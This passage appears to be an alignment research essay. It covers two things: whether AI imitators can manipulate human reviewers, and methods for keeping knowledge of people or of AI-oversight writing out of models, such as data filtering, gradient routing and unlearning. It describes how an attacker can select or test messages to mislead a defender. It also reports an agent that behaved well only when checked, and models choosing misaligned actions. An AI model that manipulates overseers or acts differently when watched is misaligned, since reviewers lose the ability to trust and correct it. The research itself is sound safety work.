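Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. This is a good reply to the claim that prediction by itself leads to an AI with its own ambitions, but it doesn't show that predictors are harmless. A perfect imitator of a fraudster still writes fraudulent emails, and if someone connects it to an email account, it will carry out the fraud. Their reply also applies best to a system that learns from a fixed record of human behavior. Most language models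 are also trained on approval, which can reward them for influencing people.

Imitation might at least limit how manipulative a system can be. Cohen and Hutter point out that a system imitating a human novelist can't produce a working plan to take over the world, because the novelist couldn't. Similarly, a system that imitated people should persuade about as well as the best human persuaders. The models held to human length and speed did perform at about that level, though they weren't pure imitators. Ordinary deployment doesn't impose those limits, and without them the models could present three times as many claims.

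### Recognizing a manipulative message

If developers can't reliably keep predictors away from people who would use them to persuade, overseers will need help noticing when a message is manipulative. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, Christiano imagined AI systems that would read his incoming messages before he did and warn him about their intended effect. Dai asked how such a system could tell an ordinary conversation about ethics from one in which someone else's AI was steering Christiano toward a particular ideology.

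Christiano thought that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. He found this clearest when an attacker generates many messages and uses a predictor to pick the one most likely to mislead its target. An equally capable defender can make the same kind of prediction about the message that arrives, and so will anticipate its likely effect as well as the attacker did. The defender could then block the message or explain the mistake it is likely to cause.

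The defender doesn't see the messages that the attacker rejected. Suppose an attacker always writes two natural-sounding messages and sends the one that pushes the reader further toward approval. No single message looks suspicious, but the stronger of two messages beats the median 75% of the time, so about 15 of 20 messages will push harder than the median message. An honest sender would reach 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Christiano likewise expected a defender to notice, after a few instances, that the errors kept pushing in the same direction.

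This works less well when the defender can't tell whether the conclusion is an error. Twenty messages in favor of a safety method might all push toward approval because the method is good. Dai's main concern was philosophical argument, where the reader and the reader's AI may both be unsure which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth, and Carlsmith's conceptual research has the same difficulty. Christiano accepted that identifying manipulation becomes less clear-cut when nobody can say what good deliberation looks like. His argument also assumes that the defender is as capable as the attacker, which may not be true if the attacker is a company's newest model and the defender is an older one the company trusts more.

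If Christiano is right, a system that protects a reviewer from manipulation must be able to predict where she will go wrong. It would therefore have to contain the overseer model that is the danger in the argument about automated alignment research. An attacker with unrestricted access to the system could also submit drafts until it flagged one as likely to mislead her.

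## Removing knowledge of people from a model

A system that can predict a reviewer's mistakes can protect her or mislead her. Developers wouldn't have to control which it does if they could build a system that was good at research but knew little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests trying to do this by training the system in program-generated worlds.

Whether synthetic data keeps knowledge of people out of a model depends on how the data is generated. An AI could learn some physics from a program that drops blocks onto ramps at random, and it would learn almost nothing about people, but if it trained only on that, it couldn't read a research paper or follow a written request. Machine-written text would teach it more about people. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) used a synthetic collection of 2 million children's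 stories on topics that include alien encounters and deadlines. An AI would struggle to predict a story about a deadline without some idea of what makes people hurry.

Today's most capable systems learn from human text, so the practical question is whether developers can remove knowledge of people from that text or from the trained model. The best evidence comes from attempts to remove narrower subjects.

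### Filtering out a subject before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

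O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On the more demanding of two tests of the missing subject, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in other subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

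However, the filtered models did well when the test included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had limited what they remembered but not their ability to use what they had just read. An AI that started out knowing nothing about its reviewers could likewise use whatever it read about them while doing research.

A model can also learn about a subject from a few words in a document about something else. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted on English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction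 was about 1/30.

This factor compares filtered models with unfiltered ones. It grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger systems, but the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering works only on text that developers can identify. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), can work with incomplete labels. During training, a network's error on each piece of text determines how its parameters change. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that text on a chosen topic alters only a chosen part of the network. Developers delete that part after training.

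In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model's internal activity. Afterward, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen part of the network learns something that helps predict related text, the error on that text falls, which leaves less error to drive learning elsewhere in the network.

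Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a refined version of this method to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology, then deleted them. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to match an ordinary model on biology, as did a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model from which a standard method had removed biology after training needed only 50. The refined method took about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

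They measured absorption in a separate experiment with stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled, so the whole network could learn from them. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the 144 million.

Roland and colleagues tested a related design on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, which developers can switch on for some users and off for others. With complete labels, this worked about as well as filtering. When half the labels were missing, their model did as well on the switched-off subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Their model retained less knowledge of those subjects than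 the 60% suggests, since much of what helps a small model predict text on any subject is general knowledge of language.

Gradient routing might also remove a habit of exploiting oversight without removing any knowledge of overseers. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a simple game where it was supposed to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. The agent could see whether anyone would check which it had reached. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts when someone would check and to head for nearby ones otherwise. With gradient routing, seeking diamonds and seeking ghosts developed in separate modules, and the researchers could run the agent on the diamond module alone. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter language model, using monitors that have systematic blind spots,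 as human reviewers do, instead of making random mistakes.

### Why removal after training is less durable

Leike suggested that developers could selectively damage a language model's knowledge of people as a precaution. This would be much cheaper than training a new model, but the evidence on removing knowledge after training is discouraging.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that distinguishes removing a fact from hiding it. One of their datasets contained the years of major 20th-century events. They applied a removal method to all the events, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning when one war ended doesn't reveal when an unrelated organization was founded, so a model that had lost the dates should still fail. Instead, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of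 the accuracy they'd had before the removal, so most of the dates must have stayed in the network.

*Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and leaves those abilities mostly unchanged. A little more training can then undo the wrapper. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, even without further training, emphasizing relevant keywords in a prompt brought back much of the supposedly lost knowledge, and that methods strong enough to prevent this tended to damage the model's other abilities. Filtering avoids the problem because the model never learns the subject, and gradient routing reduces it because developers decide in advance where the knowledge will go.

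### From biology to people

Texts about viruses have a distinctive vocabulary, so a list of terms can help identify them. A similar list for people would have to include "thinks", "wants" and "afraid", and it would flag most novels, news stories and emails. Even a text with none of those words carries information about its author, so filtering individual tokens wouldn't help much.

Gradient routing has the same difficulty when the unwanted knowledge is deleted. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model that they had reserved for virology, the model's error on ordinary web text rose slightly more than its error on biology text. After a short period of retraining, the error on ordinary text was only 0.03 above its original level, while the error on biology was still 0.18 above, even after some retraining on biology. Retraining could repair the model without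 restoring its knowledge of virology because most ordinary text has nothing to do with the subject. The same repair would teach a model about people again, since most ordinary text involves them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, there may be no way to separate them.

An AI researcher also has to keep some knowledge of people to follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a manager asks it for a shorter version of a safety report. To decide what to cut, the AI has to work out what she already knows and what she needs for her decision. If she would also want a warning about anything she is likely to overlook, the AI has to predict what that is. A theorem prover can do without this knowledge only if someone else turns the request into a formal statement.

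Filtering looks more promising for knowledge of particular overseers. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that it works well for precise facts that come from a small number of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. A company's records of how each employee reviews research contain facts of the first kind. They are also easy to find, and a model could easily do without them. Removing them would leave it with much less information about how its overseers think.

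The AI could still learn about its overseers by working with them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each receives 10,000 tokens of comments from people every day. Together they would receive 300 million tokens in a month, as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore the missing biology. Even if the company didn't train on the comments, each copy could still use those in its context window.

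If general knowledge of people could be removed from a model, the AI would at least take longer to work out what kind of reviewer it was dealing with, because it would first have to learn what kinds there are.

### Leaving out writing about AI

A less ambitious option is to let a model learn about people but leave writing about AI risk and AI oversight out of its training data. This writing is easier to identify than writing about people. Some of it discusses which mistakes overseers are likely to miss. It also contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive their developers, and a model might learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave.

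In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary text and another on ordinary text without the documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and similar characters negatively, which were about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. They then tested the models on two sets of questions, each of which described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only the first set.

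| Misaligned choices | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the writing helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The difference persisted after Tice and colleagues trained the models further to act as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time in the first set of situations, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding examples, good or bad, lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

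After the assistant training, the model that had seen extra examples of bad behavior also did better than the one that had seen only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away. If so, a model that has never read about misaligned AI may not be the safest starting point.

These results are limited evidence about the models' dispositions, because the models were small and chose between two written answers in situations where they couldn't actually mislead anyone. The experiment didn't measure the models' knowledge of oversight. The most successful version was trained on more text about AI systems in high-stakes situations than the ordinary one, so its better behavior can't have come from ignorance of the subject, and it may well have had more knowledge of how people try to control such systems.

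An automated alignment researcher trained without this writing would lack its own field's literature, including why earlier methods failed, and would have to rediscover much of it. Its developers could give it selected papers as it needed them, and they would then know what it had read. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information from a passage in their prompt, so an AI given a paper about reviewers' blind spots would still learn where those blind spots are.

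A company could instead put the literature into a removable module, as Roland and colleagues did with virology, and switch it off in systems that design chips or write ordinary software. Those systems would lose little they need, but the automated alignment researcher would need the module switched on.
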